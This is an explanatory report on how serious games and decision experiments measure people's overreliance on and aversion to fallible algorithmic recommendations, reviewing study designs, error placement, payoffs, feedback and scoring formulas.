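# Serious games as a test of how people decide when an algorithmic recommendation may be wrong

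## What a decision game with a fallible recommendation is

A decision game with a fallible recommendation is an experiment in which a system proposes an action, a person decides whether to take it, and the proposal is sometimes wrong. The system may be a statistical formula, a cockpit alarm or a language model. Often it is a script into which the experimenters have written deliberate errors. The experimenters want to see whether the person can tell wrong proposals from right ones, and how the person responds to the wrong ones.

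In this report, the *recommendation* is the action or answer the system proposes, which the participant is free to reject. *Adherence* is choosing what the system recommended, for whatever reason, and an *override* is choosing anything else. *Overreliance* is adherence to a wrong recommendation, and *underreliance* is overriding a right one.

Many institutions let a system make recommendations and rely on a person to catch its errors, and the law has begun to require this in some settings. Missed errors can do serious damage. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), links excessive reliance on AI systems to harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths.

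### Games, one-off tasks and survey experiments

A serious game is a game built for a purpose other than entertainment. Pérez, Castro and López (2023), in *Serious Games and AI*, credit the term to Clark Abt, who studied games in the 1970s as a way to convey political and educational ideas. Most serious games since then, such as flight simulators, have taught or trained people. The games in this report are used to observe people instead. Researchers build a small world with rules, let people act in it under controlled conditions, and record what they do. Gamification differs from serious games because it adds game elements, such as points, to an activity that is not a game.

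In a playable game, choices have consequences inside the game. *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (Solans, Beretta and colleagues, 2022) uses a game about drilling for oil. The player sees a map of 32 by 32 cells, some forest and some desert, and gets 25 clicks. Each click drills a well and reveals how much oil is there. The player loses points for drilling in the forest but not in the desert. Neighbouring cells hold similar amounts of oil, so each well helps the player decide where to drill next. In some versions, a support system suggests a cell before each click by highlighting it. A player who follows a bad suggestion can't get the click back and has learned about the wrong part of the map.

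In a one-off decision task, the participant makes a decision without a simulated world around it. For example, the participant looks at a photograph of a man, guesses his weight, hears some advice and guesses again. Pay may depend on the answer, but nothing carries over to a later decision. Researchers often run dozens of these tasks in a row, which makes the session feel like a game, but it isn't one in the sense used here.

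In a survey experiment, respondents read randomly assigned versions of a situation and say what they would do, but they don't act. *Automation*, a 1990s report to NASA by Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, describes a close forerunner. Skitka wrote scenarios about an aeroplane, a car and a nuclear power plant in which a computer and the ordinary gauges could disagree. She told respondents how reliable each was (99, 80 or 50 percent) and varied how serious a mistake would be. In the aeroplane version, each respondent made eighteen judgments, one for every combination, whereas a modern survey experiment would more often assign combinations at random. The format is useful because respondents see both reliability figures, so those who side with a less reliable computer have not simply forgotten to look at the gauges.

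### One trial, step by step

Solans and colleagues break the interaction into four steps: the environment provides an input, the system recommends an action, the human decides, and the environment returns a reward. Many experiments add a step before the recommendation, in which the participant commits to their own judgment. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), for example, the participant looks at an image and picks an answer before seeing the AI's. If the two differ, the participant may keep the first answer or switch. The experimenters told all participants that the AI was right 85 percent of the time, which was true, and that it could occasionally miss images that seem easy to the human eye.

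The evidence at the start must include some *private information*, meaning evidence that the participant has and the system lacks. Otherwise, overriding the recommendation is a guess. In the image task, the private information is the participant's own eyesight, together with the warning that it is sometimes more accurate than the AI's.

Recording a participant's judgment before the recommendation arrives shows whether the two disagree. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) records a probability both before and after the recommendation. In 3,122 cases, 5.2 percent of the total, a participant was at least 90 percent sure of one answer, received a recommendation for the other, and changed the probability by five percentage points or less. A researcher with only the final answers could not distinguish these cases from ones in which the participant wavered and then returned to the original answer.

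The participant then chooses whether to keep their first answer or switch to the system's. Switching is often sensible, but it depends on how sure the participant was. Suppose there are two possible answers, the system is right 85 percent of the time whichever is correct, and its errors are independent of the participant's. A participant who is 80 percent sure of A holds odds of 4 to 1 in favor of A. If the system answers B, the participant should multiply those odds by 15/85, which leaves about 0.7 to 1, so B is now more likely, at roughly 59 percent. A participant who started out 90 percent sure of A ends at about 1.6 to 1 and should stay with A.

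Some tasks let participants decline to answer, as in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). In a study with 853 people, advice that appeared automatically sharply reduced how often they declined, whether or not money depended on the result.

Last, the participant may learn the outcome. People can see when the system fails if they get feedback after every trial, but they have to infer it if feedback comes late or covers many decisions at once. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), participants played six games with several AI advisors, saw a score at the end of each game, and then had to say in which situations they thought each advisor had been wrong.

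### Two opposite failures

People can make two kinds of mistake with a recommendation: following a bad one or rejecting a good one. Each mistake has its own founding experiment and a surprisingly separate literature. The experiments are old, and their "systems" were a scripted cockpit monitor, a statistical model and an average of other people's guesses, so their percentages should not be read as estimates of how people treat current AI. They matter because later researchers adopted their designs and vocabulary.

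*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a system's output over available contrary information. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested for it with a simplified flight simulator; Skitka's NASA report describes the procedure. Eighty students flew eight short flights. They kept a target aligned with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half of them also had an automated monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could fail but said the gauges and map were always right.

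The aid did not announce six of the 100 events, and for another six it gave an instruction that conflicted with the instrument readings. This design allows two kinds of error. An *error of omission* is failing to respond to an event because the aid did not announce it. An *error of commission* is following the aid's instruction when other information shows it to be wrong.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 percent), while students without it missed 0.18 (3 percent). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions (about 65 percent), and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

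Skitka and colleagues present the students without the aid as the better performers. Those students did better on the events where the aid failed, but over all 100 events the aided group got 88.7 right and the unaided group 83.7, because the aid helped a good deal whenever it worked. Anyone who uses the experiment to argue against decision aids has to account for that higher score. The experiment does show that an aid can raise the average score and still produce errors that people would hardly ever make alone.

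The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that its instructions were right about 82 percent of the time when the true figure was 94 percent. Those who said the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors of commission (a correlation of 0.66). But they answered the questionnaire after the flights, so they may have been explaining their behaviour in hindsight.

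*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the empirical work, found that imperfect decision aids lead to both omission and commission errors. It also found that complacency, a related lapse in monitoring, affects experts as well as novices and does not go away with simple practice. Research has since moved from cockpits to AI at work, and Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*.

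*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm but accept the same or worse advice from a person. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion*, a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey that reports five studies. In the first, 361 participants played an admissions officer at a business school. They read the files of real past applicants and predicted how each had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model built on the same kind of data also made predictions. Before the paid round, some participants made 15 practice forecasts and saw how they had done, some saw how the model had done, some saw both, and some saw nothing. Each participant then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for all of the next ten applicants. The bonus was a dollar for every forecast within five percentiles of the applicant's actual rank.

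The model was the better forecaster in all five studies. In the first, it would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. Yet in all four studies that varied what participants saw, those who had watched the model perform, and so make mistakes, were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 83 percent saw the model beat the human, and even among them the drop was statistically significant in three of the four studies. Watching a human forecaster err did not significantly reduce participants' willingness to bet on the human. In the last study, the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts, so attachment to one's own opinion cannot fully explain the results.

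Participants chose their forecaster for all ten applicants before seeing any of the model's predictions, so the design provides limited evidence about overriding. Their choice was closer to declining to hire an advisor than to rejecting a piece of advice. When researchers follow people from one recommendation to the next, the reaction to an apparent mistake can be much milder. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, participants who had just held firm against a recommendation that looked clearly wrong to them moved their stated probability by an average of 0.049 on the next task, compared with 0.079 otherwise. After adjustment for differences between participants, rounds and starting beliefs, the remaining drop in movement toward the recommendation was 0.007.

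Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, then found the reverse of aversion. Their first experiment was the weight-guessing task. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds (the man weighed 164), but some read that it came from other people and some that it came from an algorithm. The label was truthful either way, since the algorithm was an average of earlier participants' guesses. The measure was *weight on advice*:

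weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 143 pounds, is advised 163 and settles on 153 has given the advice a weight of 0.5, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it outright). Participants gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. The same preference appeared when they forecast the chart positions of songs, and even when they predicted how attractive one stranger would find another. Researchers in the field predicted the opposite result for the attraction experiment.

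The two sets of findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Participants in Logg's experiments never saw the algorithm make a mistake, and in the 2015 studies, people who had not seen the model perform also leaned toward it or had no preference. Lay people therefore often start out willing to use algorithmic advice and become less willing after seeing it fail. The participants who gave nearly perfect algorithmic advice a weight of 0.45 still relied on it too little, even though they preferred it to advice from people. The preference also has limits. In Logg's last experiment, 70 national security professionals heavily discounted advice from either source, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of lay participants.

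People don't always rely too much or too little on a fallible recommendation. Solans and colleagues found that players of their drilling game relied on the system roughly as much as its accuracy justified.

### Following a recommendation one thinks is wrong

A driver's navigation app recommends turning left over a bridge that the driver saw workers closing that morning. The driver thinks the app is wrong but turns left anyway, perhaps because there are passengers in the car and a wrong turn is easier to explain if the driver was following the app.

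This is *reluctance to override*, which means following a recommendation while believing it to be wrong. Adherence alone does not reveal it, because a driver who never noticed the workers would also have turned left, as would one who noticed them and concluded that the app must have information that the bridge had reopened. All three drivers take the same route, but they need different remedies. The inattentive driver needs to look up, and the persuaded driver may need better information about the app, but the reluctant driver already correctly believes the app is wrong.

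The flight-simulator experiment has the same gap. A student who pressed the button on a false instruction may have been too busy with the joystick to check the gauges, or may have checked them and obeyed anyway. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a more suggestive case, in which professional pilots on simulated flights saw a false message announcing an engine fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running. They may well have believed in the fire while the warning was in front of them, so their later answers at a desk don't establish that they shut the engine down reluctantly.

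Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, divide automation bias in a similar way. In the weak form, people follow the system without consulting the contrary evidence. In the strong form, they follow it even after paying attention to that evidence. The strong form is still broader than reluctance, because it includes people who weigh the evidence and mistakenly decide that the system is more reliable than their own judgement. They also describe a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers in which the motives were plainer. Many did not think risk-assessment tools especially reliable at predicting future behaviour, but preferred to use them because doing so lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions.

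Klingbeil and colleagues ran a trust game in 2024 in which participants studied another player's record, judged how likely that player was to cooperate, and then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who judged the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6 percent cooperated without advice, and 44 percent did when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite this as strong support for the existence of strong automation bias. It is good evidence that people will act against a judgment they have just made, but participants made that judgment before the advice arrived. Some of the 44 percent may have changed their minds after reading the advice, and others may have followed it while still expecting to lose.

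## Building the game: the task, the errors, the payoffs and the feedback

The design of the game mostly determines whether an experimenter can tell a persuaded participant from a reluctant one. The designer has to choose the task, how and when the recommendations go wrong, what the player loses by making a mistake, and what the player sees afterwards. None of these choices has one right answer, but a poor choice usually shows in the data.

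Solans and colleagues describe in unusual detail how they built their drilling game, including the parts that took trial and error. Each participant played an easy, a medium and a hard map. 435 people played 1,305 games, and a control group of 27 played without advice.

### The task

The drilling game's maps are randomly generated, so no player starts with experience of finding oil on them. This makes recruitment cheap, and it also means that anything the player knows and the adviser doesn't comes from inside the game, from the wells drilled so far and the visible terrain. Solans and colleagues found no significant differences in score or reliance by age, education or profession, as one would hope in a task that doesn't reward prior expertise.

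People are still learning the task while the experimenters are trying to measure how they treat advice. The typical score per well was 69 points out of 100 on the first map a player saw and 79 on the third. Advice raised the median by less than that on every map, from 80 to 88 on the easy one, from 66 to 71 on the medium one and from 61 to 62 on the hard one. If every player had met the best adviser last, improvement from practice could have been mistaken for the effect of good advice. Solans and colleagues avoided this by combining all six orders of the maps with all six orders of adviser quality.

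Setting a game's difficulty requires a pilot study. Before their main study, Solans and colleagues had 120 people play candidate maps without advice. On some maps, many players scored highly from the first clicks. The researchers called these players "luckers" and took a high share of them as a sign that a map was too simple. They chose the medium and hard maps from those with the fewest luckers.

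A task can also be so hard that people lack the knowledge to override a wrong recommendation. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) gave 175 adults recommendations from real image-recognition models on two tasks: telling similar animals apart, such as leopards and jaguars, and judging which of two photographs showed more people. Without advice, participants got 59 percent of the animal questions right, not far above chance, and 72 percent of the crowd questions. When the advice was wrong, they rejected it 22 percent of the time for animals and 35 percent for crowds. The animal figure partly reflects ignorance, so on its own it could make participants seem more deferential than they were.

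The alternative is a task that professionals already know. They bring private information that instructions cannot supply, and the results bear more directly on their work. But the experimenter no longer knows exactly what each participant knows, and self-assessment is a poor substitute for a test. When Suresh and colleagues tested people's knowledge of machine learning, more of the low scorers than of the medium or high scorers had called themselves experts.

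*I Can Do Better Than Your AI* (Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues, 2019) found that this kind of self-assurance also changes how people treat advice. Its 529 participants played the Diner's Dilemma, in which three diners split every bill equally and each orders either a hotdog or a lobster. If everyone orders hotdogs, each diner gets 20 points. A lone lobster-eater gets 24, and if all three order lobster, they get about 13 each. The other two diners were programs that tended to copy the player's previous order, with some random betrayal and forgiveness, so the player had to work out how they would respond over roughly 50 rounds. Whenever the player moved the mouse over an adviser called the Dining Guru, it recommended a dish.

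People who said they were familiar with games of this kind followed the Guru's advice less, even though they reported trusting it more. They also did worse on a test of how well they knew the rules. Showing the reasoning behind the advice raised adherence only among those who claimed the least familiarity, from about 30 to about 40 percent. Schaffer and colleagues suggest that the players who claimed more familiarity may have been polite in the questionnaire, or may have thought the Guru was good but that they could do better.

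They were mostly wrong about that. An error-free Guru would have picked the better dish in 78 percent of rounds, compared with 59 percent for the players, and even the version with the largest errors would have picked it in 60 percent. A player who followed every recommendation would have lost nothing on average. The Diner's Dilemma is therefore a good test of underreliance but a poor test of overreliance, because players had so little to gain from learning when to reject a recommendation.

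In the drilling game, by contrast, players without advice outscored even the most accurate adviser on every map, by 80 to 69 on the easy map and by a single point on the other two. Advice still helped. Across the three maps, players with the most accurate adviser reached a median of 77 points per well, where the adviser alone would have scored 74. Players with the least accurate one reached 70, where it would have scored 33. They searched about as widely as players without advice did, but drilled fewer poor wells. When the player and the adviser together can beat either one alone, players have a reason to accept some recommendations and reject others, which is the behaviour that most of these experiments were designed to observe.

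In rock-paper-scissors, the right move depends on an opponent who is trying to guess what the player will do. In *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024), 88 people played 50 rounds against human opponents with help from an algorithm that looked for patterns in the opponent's play. The players rejected 50.2 percent of the recommendations that contradicted their own first choice, and finished with an average score of 50.13, where 50 is break-even.

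Gill and colleagues describe this as underuse of the algorithm, and on average it was, since players who consistently followed it would have won 35.2 percent of rounds instead of 30.8. But that is only about two extra wins in 50 rounds, and luck alone commonly changes the number of wins by about three, so few players could have noticed the benefit from their results. Their one other clue was that they had all played 50 rounds against the same algorithm earlier, and it had beaten about 60 percent of them. Giving the algorithm a small advantage makes the game realistic, but a designer who does this should expect sensible people to disagree about whether the algorithm helps.

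Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, went furthest in controlling what the player knows. Their 703 participants played a card game of 24 rounds. In each round, the player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the whole pile. The player then saw an AI's estimate of the chance that the card was red and could revise the guess. The AI's estimate was about as informative as seeing 13 cards. This design lets the experimenters know exactly what evidence the player and the AI each had and which guess was better, which nobody can know when a doctor reads a scan. However, the task does not resemble any real job.

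### The errors

If the system in a game errs as rarely as a good real one, players see too few errors for the experimenter to study. When one recommendation in ten is wrong, a player needs about 120 rounds to see twelve wrong ones. Suresh and colleagues needed only 24 rounds because they chose questions so that half of the recommendations were wrong. Participants rejected 28.7 percent of the incorrect recommendations and 9.5 percent of the correct ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent but still followed most of the wrong advice.

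It is unclear how badly this reflects on the participants. On ordinary test images the models were right between 72 and 93 percent of the time, and participants who watched the videos about the models heard those figures. Someone who gets 59 percent of animal questions right is less likely to be right than even the weakest model, so on a typical animal question they should accept the model's answer when the two disagree. On crowd questions, a typical participant would be as likely to be right as the weakest model and less likely than the others. This assumes that people and models err independently. The questions without advice suggest that they did, because participants did equally well whether the recommendation they weren't shown was right or wrong.

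A good part of the adherence to wrong advice was therefore reasonable given the published accuracy figures, even though those figures no longer held in the session. Participants should still have overridden the advice when they were very sure of their own answer, but we can't tell from an average whether they did. A designer who puts many errors into a session must either tell participants the true error rate or accept that the experiment itself causes some of the overreliance.

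The error rate also affects how carefully people check the advice. *Verification Learning Theory*, a theoretical paper from 2026, starts from earlier findings that people who have seen an automated aid err check its advice more. It adds that people who have found an assistant to be always right can sensibly copy it. The paper calls one possible result the accuracy paradox, in which an assistant that never errs teaches its users less about judging for themselves than one they know to be fallible. If that is right, a game with a single late error tests people who have stopped checking, while a game with frequent errors tests people who check all the time. A jump in decision times after the first error would be a sign that players had started checking again.

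The timing of the first error may also matter. In the rock-paper-scissors experiment, players who got more winning recommendations in the first five rounds rejected less advice later (a correlation of −0.29). Losing recommendations in those five rounds had no clear relation to later rejection, but losing recommendations over the first 20 rounds were correlated with more rejection (0.31). These are only correlations, since the experiment did not assign good and bad starts at random. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* describes an earlier experiment about kitchen policies in which people whose first suggestion was correct relied on the AI more than people whose first suggestion was incorrect. If every participant meets the first error on the same trial, the experimenter can't separate a reaction to the error from ordinary practice or fatigue, so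 randomly varying the trial is safer.

Errors in the drilling game vary in size. The most accurate adviser makes 20 random test drills, fits a statistical model to the results, and recommends a random cell from the fifth of the map that the model predicts is richest. The two weaker advisers shift such a recommendation by a random distance, usually small for the medium adviser and large for the poor one. Solans and colleagues tuned the shifts in preliminary tests so that players wouldn't immediately notice how good or bad the advice was.

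Players noticed anyway. They drilled closer to the recommendations of the better advisers, and after the first click with the worst one they drilled about as far from its suggestions as two random cells lie from each other, some 17 cells. Distance is a sensitive measure, and it suits a game in which nearby cells hold similar amounts of oil. But no single recommendation in this game is simply right or wrong, so there is no clean way to count how many wrong ones a player rejected. (In the exit survey, players rated the three advisers much more alike than their clicks would suggest.)

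The most important choice about errors is whether participants can use their private information to detect them. Suresh and colleagues divided their wrong recommendations into abnormal ones, which came with a sign that something was wrong, and normal ones, which did not. In the crowd task, abnormal cases had a dark, blurry or damaged photograph, and participants rejected 41 percent of the abnormal errors and 30 percent of the normal ones. In the animal task, the sign was in the model's output, which gave both animals low and nearly equal probabilities. Participants rejected 28 percent of those errors and 15 percent of the normal ones.

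The animal result is harder to interpret because the probabilities appeared only in a video, and watching it did not increase rejection overall. After watching it, people with more mathematical knowledge tended to reject more and those with less tended to reject less, but most of these differences could be due to chance. The researchers also picked the questions by hand, with one normal and one abnormal error for each type of image, so the particular pictures may explain some of the gap.

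Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez could adjust the player's private information by choosing which cards to show. Suppose the AI puts the chance of red at 46 percent, but 39 of the 65 cards, or 60 percent, are red. In one group, the experimenters made each black card in such a case four times as likely as each red one to enter the player's sample. The player would typically see about 7 red cards among the 21 shown and conclude, in line with the AI's estimate, that black was the better guess. In another group, the experimenters favored red cards instead, so the player would typically see about 17 red cards and have good reason to doubt the AI. A third group saw a fair sample.

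The experimenters call the property they varied *alignment*, meaning here how well the AI's confidence fits with the player's. They measure its absence by looking for pairs of situations in which both the player and the AI were at least as confident of red in the second as in the first, yet red was actually more likely in the first. The largest such reversal is the *maximum alignment error*:

maximum alignment error = max [ P(red | a, h) − P(red | a′, h′) ], over all a ≤ a′ and h ≤ h′

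where a and a′ are levels of the AI's confidence in red, and h and h′ levels of the player's. A player who trusts higher confidence more will go wrong wherever there is a reversal. The error was 0.20 in the group whose cards echoed the AI's mistakes, 0.10 in the group whose cards exposed them, and 0.06 with fair samples.

Players who began with the worse guess were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end with the better one in the two well-aligned groups. A fourth group saw the same misleading cards as the first, but with AI estimates that the experimenters had corrected using data from 302 earlier players. The correction raised the share of better final guesses by only about 2 points. Two games with equally accurate advisers and equally attentive players can therefore produce quite different override rates, because in one of them the player's evidence repeats the adviser's mistake.

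Solans and colleagues tested a version of their adviser that ignored the cost of drilling in the forest, and they told players about this flaw. When the forest cost was 40 points per well, players scored a median of 71 with this adviser and 74 with one that took the cost into account, a difference that could be chance. When the cost was 20 points, the medians were 74 and 75. The scores differed little despite the size of the flaw, which suggests that players corrected for it themselves. Scores alone can't show whether they rejected the forest cells in particular or just relied less on the adviser.

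### Judgment before or after the recommendation

Gill and colleagues recorded the player's own choice before every recommendation, so they could separate recommendations that contradicted that choice from those that supported it. Players rejected 50 percent of the contradicting recommendations and 6 percent of the supporting ones, or 35 percent overall. If the adviser had agreed with players more often, the overall rate would have fallen even if players trusted it no more.

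If a game doesn't record players' answers before showing them the advice, it overstates adherence by counting answers that would have matched the advice anyway. Suppose a task has two options, the adviser is right 85 percent of the time and the player is right 72 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, they will agree on 65 percent of trials even if the player never looks at the advice. Suresh and colleagues allowed for this by withholding the recommendation on some questions. Participants' answers to those questions matched the hidden recommendation about half the time in both the animal and crowd tasks. When participants could see the recommendation, they matched it 84 percent of the time for animals and 78 percent for crowds. Comparing these rates gives a fair estimate of how much the advice moved people on average, but it can't show which answers the advice changed.

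Asking players for their own answer before showing them the AI's recommendation alters the behaviour under study. In its review of earlier work, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) lists doing this among the measures that reduce overreliance. An experiment that always collects a first answer will therefore tend to understate how much people defer in workplaces where the recommendation is on the screen from the start. An experimenter who wants both a first answer and a realistic measure of deference can assign the order at random and compare the groups.

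A game can also let players ask for advice. In the Diner's Dilemma, players moved the mouse to see the recommendation of the Guru, the game's adviser, so the researchers could distinguish those who never looked at it from those who looked and disagreed. Schaffer and colleagues acknowledge that this only reduces the difficulty of telling whether advice changed a choice, because a player who looks and then orders lobster might have ordered lobster anyway. Players who ask for advice are also not a random sample of those who would benefit from it.

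### Payoffs and ways to answer

Players of the drilling game took about 1.5 seconds per well without advice and 2.2 seconds with it, which is quick for deciding whether to trust an adviser. Solans and colleagues say their payments were meant to keep people attentive, not to imitate high stakes. Suresh and colleagues paid nothing extra for correct answers because participants could have found them with a reverse image search. The card game paid 12 pence per point. Gill and colleagues paid for 12 randomly chosen rounds out of 200, which gave players a reason to take every round seriously. A win earned two euros and a draw earned one.

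The choice of permitted answers matters as much as the pay. If someone who has no idea must still pick an option, the guess is counted as an adherence or an override, and researchers can't distinguish it from a considered decision. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants in total, in which people could always decline to answer. The six questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated feature. The experimenters chose details that people rarely write about, and the language model they used got them wrong almost every time.

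In the first experiment, people without the model declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6 percent. In a repeat with prerecorded wrong answers, the figures were 44 and 3 percent. The extra answers were mostly wrong. In the later experiments, among participants with no money at stake, those without AI answered 27.5 percent of the questions correctly and those with it 9.2 percent. Some people with AI must have given up answers they would have got right without it. Average confidence, measured in only one experiment, was 30 on a 100-point scale without AI and 76 with it.

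In three of the experiments, half of the participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined to answer. Under this rule, answering is worthwhile only for someone who is more than 50 percent sure. Where people could choose whether to consult the AI, those with money at stake consulted it somewhat less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in one experiment). Where the advice appeared automatically, the payment rule raised the share of correct answers from 7 to 14 percent and the share of refusals from 1 to 7 percent. People under the same rule who had no AI declined 39 percent of the time. Over the six questions, the average participant would lose about 39 cents with AI and about 4 cents without it.

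AI made people much less willing to say "I don't know", whether or not money was at stake. Money had a small effect on that willingness and, contrary to the experimenters' prediction, AI did not weaken it. The experimenters also argue that people can't have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was nearly always wrong. That fits the results people got, but it is less clear that they had reason to distrust the advice. Someone who thinks language models are usually right about films will reasonably answer when the model supplies an answer. As the experimenters acknowledge, nobody has yet tested whether refusals fall as much when the advice is usually correct.

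Adding questions to a game may change how people play it. In the experiment that asked for confidence after every answer, people who had no AI and no money at stake declined to answer only 17 percent of the time. In the next experiment, which dropped the confidence question, the same kind of group declined 32 percent of the time. The experimenters suspect that having to state a confidence level had nudged people into guessing. The two experiments used different people, so this isn't certain, but a question that nearly halves how often people decline would be a serious problem.

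### Feedback

A player of the drilling game sees a well's yield at once, but only for the cell they drilled. A player who rejects a recommendation can only infer the recommended cell's yield from nearby wells. Many real decisions have the same gap in feedback. A court finds out whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the judge releases the defendant, and a lender finds out whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses such cases under the name *selective labels*.

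De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, work out what this gap does to a person who is trying to learn whether a machine is any good. Theirs is a mathematical model, with no participants. A doctor repeatedly decides whether to order a biopsy, and both the doctor and a machine judge whether disease is present. The doctor orders the biopsy if the two judgments together make disease likely enough, and learns the truth only from a biopsy. The machine is either better or worse than the doctor, and the doctor starts with some odds that it is better. After each biopsy the doctor revises them:

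new odds = old odds × (chance that a better machine makes this call) / (chance that a worse machine makes this call)

Both chances take the biopsy result as given. If there is no biopsy, the odds stay as they were.

An invented example shows how this goes wrong. Suppose a better machine detects 90 percent of diseased patients and raises a false alarm for 10 percent of healthy ones, while a worse machine detects 70 percent and raises a false alarm for 30 percent. Each correct alarm multiplies the doctor's odds that the machine is the better one by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. Each false alarm multiplies them by 0.1/0.3, which cuts them to a third. Suppose also that the machine is the better one, the doctor follows it, and 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease. The machine flags 90 sick patients and 90 healthy ones. Because each false alarm shifts the odds much more than each correct alarm, the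 odds fall even though the machine is the better one. The 810 healthy patients whom the machine correctly cleared never have a biopsy, so the doctor never counts them in its favour.

The doctor's confidence in the machine falls until the doctor goes back to deciding alone. The doctor then orders biopsies based on their own suspicions, and the results test the machine's negative calls as well as its alarms. This evidence tends to make the better machine look better, so the doctor's confidence recovers. The doctor starts to follow the machine again, and the false alarms accumulate as before. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that when the disease is rare enough, the doctor's belief in a better machine keeps rising and falling forever. With the numbers above, this happens when up to about a third of patients have the disease.

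When the disease is common, the doctor can make the opposite mistake and settle permanently on the belief that a worse machine is better. Most of the machine's alarms prove right, and the patients it misses get no biopsy and so go undiagnosed. With the same numbers, this becomes possible once about 65 percent of patients have the disease.

The biopsy model depends heavily on the assumption that the doctor learns nothing from patients who had no biopsy. A good statistician would learn something from how often the machine raises an alarm, even without knowing which alarms were right. Experiments are needed to establish how closely real people resemble the doctor in the model. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) assumes instead that people who use an AI's answers without verifying them come to overrate it. Still, the biopsy model gives a reason to interpret override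 rates cautiously. As ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023) points out, people who keep overriding a good machine need not be averse to algorithms. They may never have seen the evidence in its favour.

A game can close the gap by showing what the rejected option would have brought. Rock-paper-scissors does this automatically, since a player who sees the opponent's move can work out how either choice would have fared. Gill and colleagues found that players used this information unevenly. Players who had rejected contradicting advice and lost were less likely to reject advice again if the recommended move would have won, but players who had won showed no detectable response to how the other choice would have turned out. Showing players both outcomes therefore doesn't guarantee that they will learn from them. It also makes the game less like a court or a clinic,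 where not knowing what the other choice would have brought is part of the problem.

Even complete feedback can mislead when luck affects the outcome. In the card game, a player who bets on red when 60 percent of the pile is red makes the better guess but still loses four times in ten. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez therefore judged guesses against the more common colour in the pile instead of the card that came up. The players saw only the card, so a player who abandons good advice after an unlucky draw is responding to the feedback they received.

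Delayed feedback makes it even harder to tell which decision was at fault. In the game used in *Biased Error Attribution*, the player commands five aircraft in a naval battle of up to seven minutes. Once a minute, one AI adviser recommends how many aircraft to send to defend the player's own carrier, and another recommends how many to send to attack the enemy's. The final score appears only when the battle ends. Scores depended mainly on the timing of the defence, and players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time. The defence adviser favoured sending them early and together, so it was the adviser players should have overridden.

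After a bad result, the 26 players whose data the researchers analysed often changed the timing of their attack. Many switched from attacking early to attacking late, even when they left their defence unchanged, although the timing had little to do with the loss. A change of strategy after losing therefore does not necessarily show that players were learning. The researchers suggest that players blamed the loss on weak defence and tried to fix it by holding aircraft back from the attack. This is plausible, but the sample is small and the design allows other explanations. The game displayed every negative score as zero, so the final message could look the same after a narrow defeat and a heavy one. The poorly trained advisers also appeared only in the easiest battles, which makes it hard to separate the effect of bad advice from that of a weak opponent.

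## Scoring the decisions

In each trial, the recommendation is right or wrong, and the participant follows or overrides it. Researchers calculate nearly all their scores from the counts of these four outcomes.

| | Followed | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation right** | Correct adherence (RF) | Detrimental override (RO) |
| **Recommendation wrong** | Overreliance (WF) | Corrective override (WO) |

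If the letters stand for the number of trials in each cell, the main rates are:

adherence rate = (RF + WF) / all trials

appropriate reliance = (RF + WO) / all trials

adherence to right recommendations = RF / (RF + RO)

underreliance rate = RO / (RF + RO)

corrective override rate = WO / (WF + WO)

overreliance rate = WF / (WF + WO)

In a task with two possible answers, appropriate reliance equals the share of final answers that are correct. With three or more possible answers, these measures can differ, because a participant can override a wrong recommendation and pick another wrong answer.

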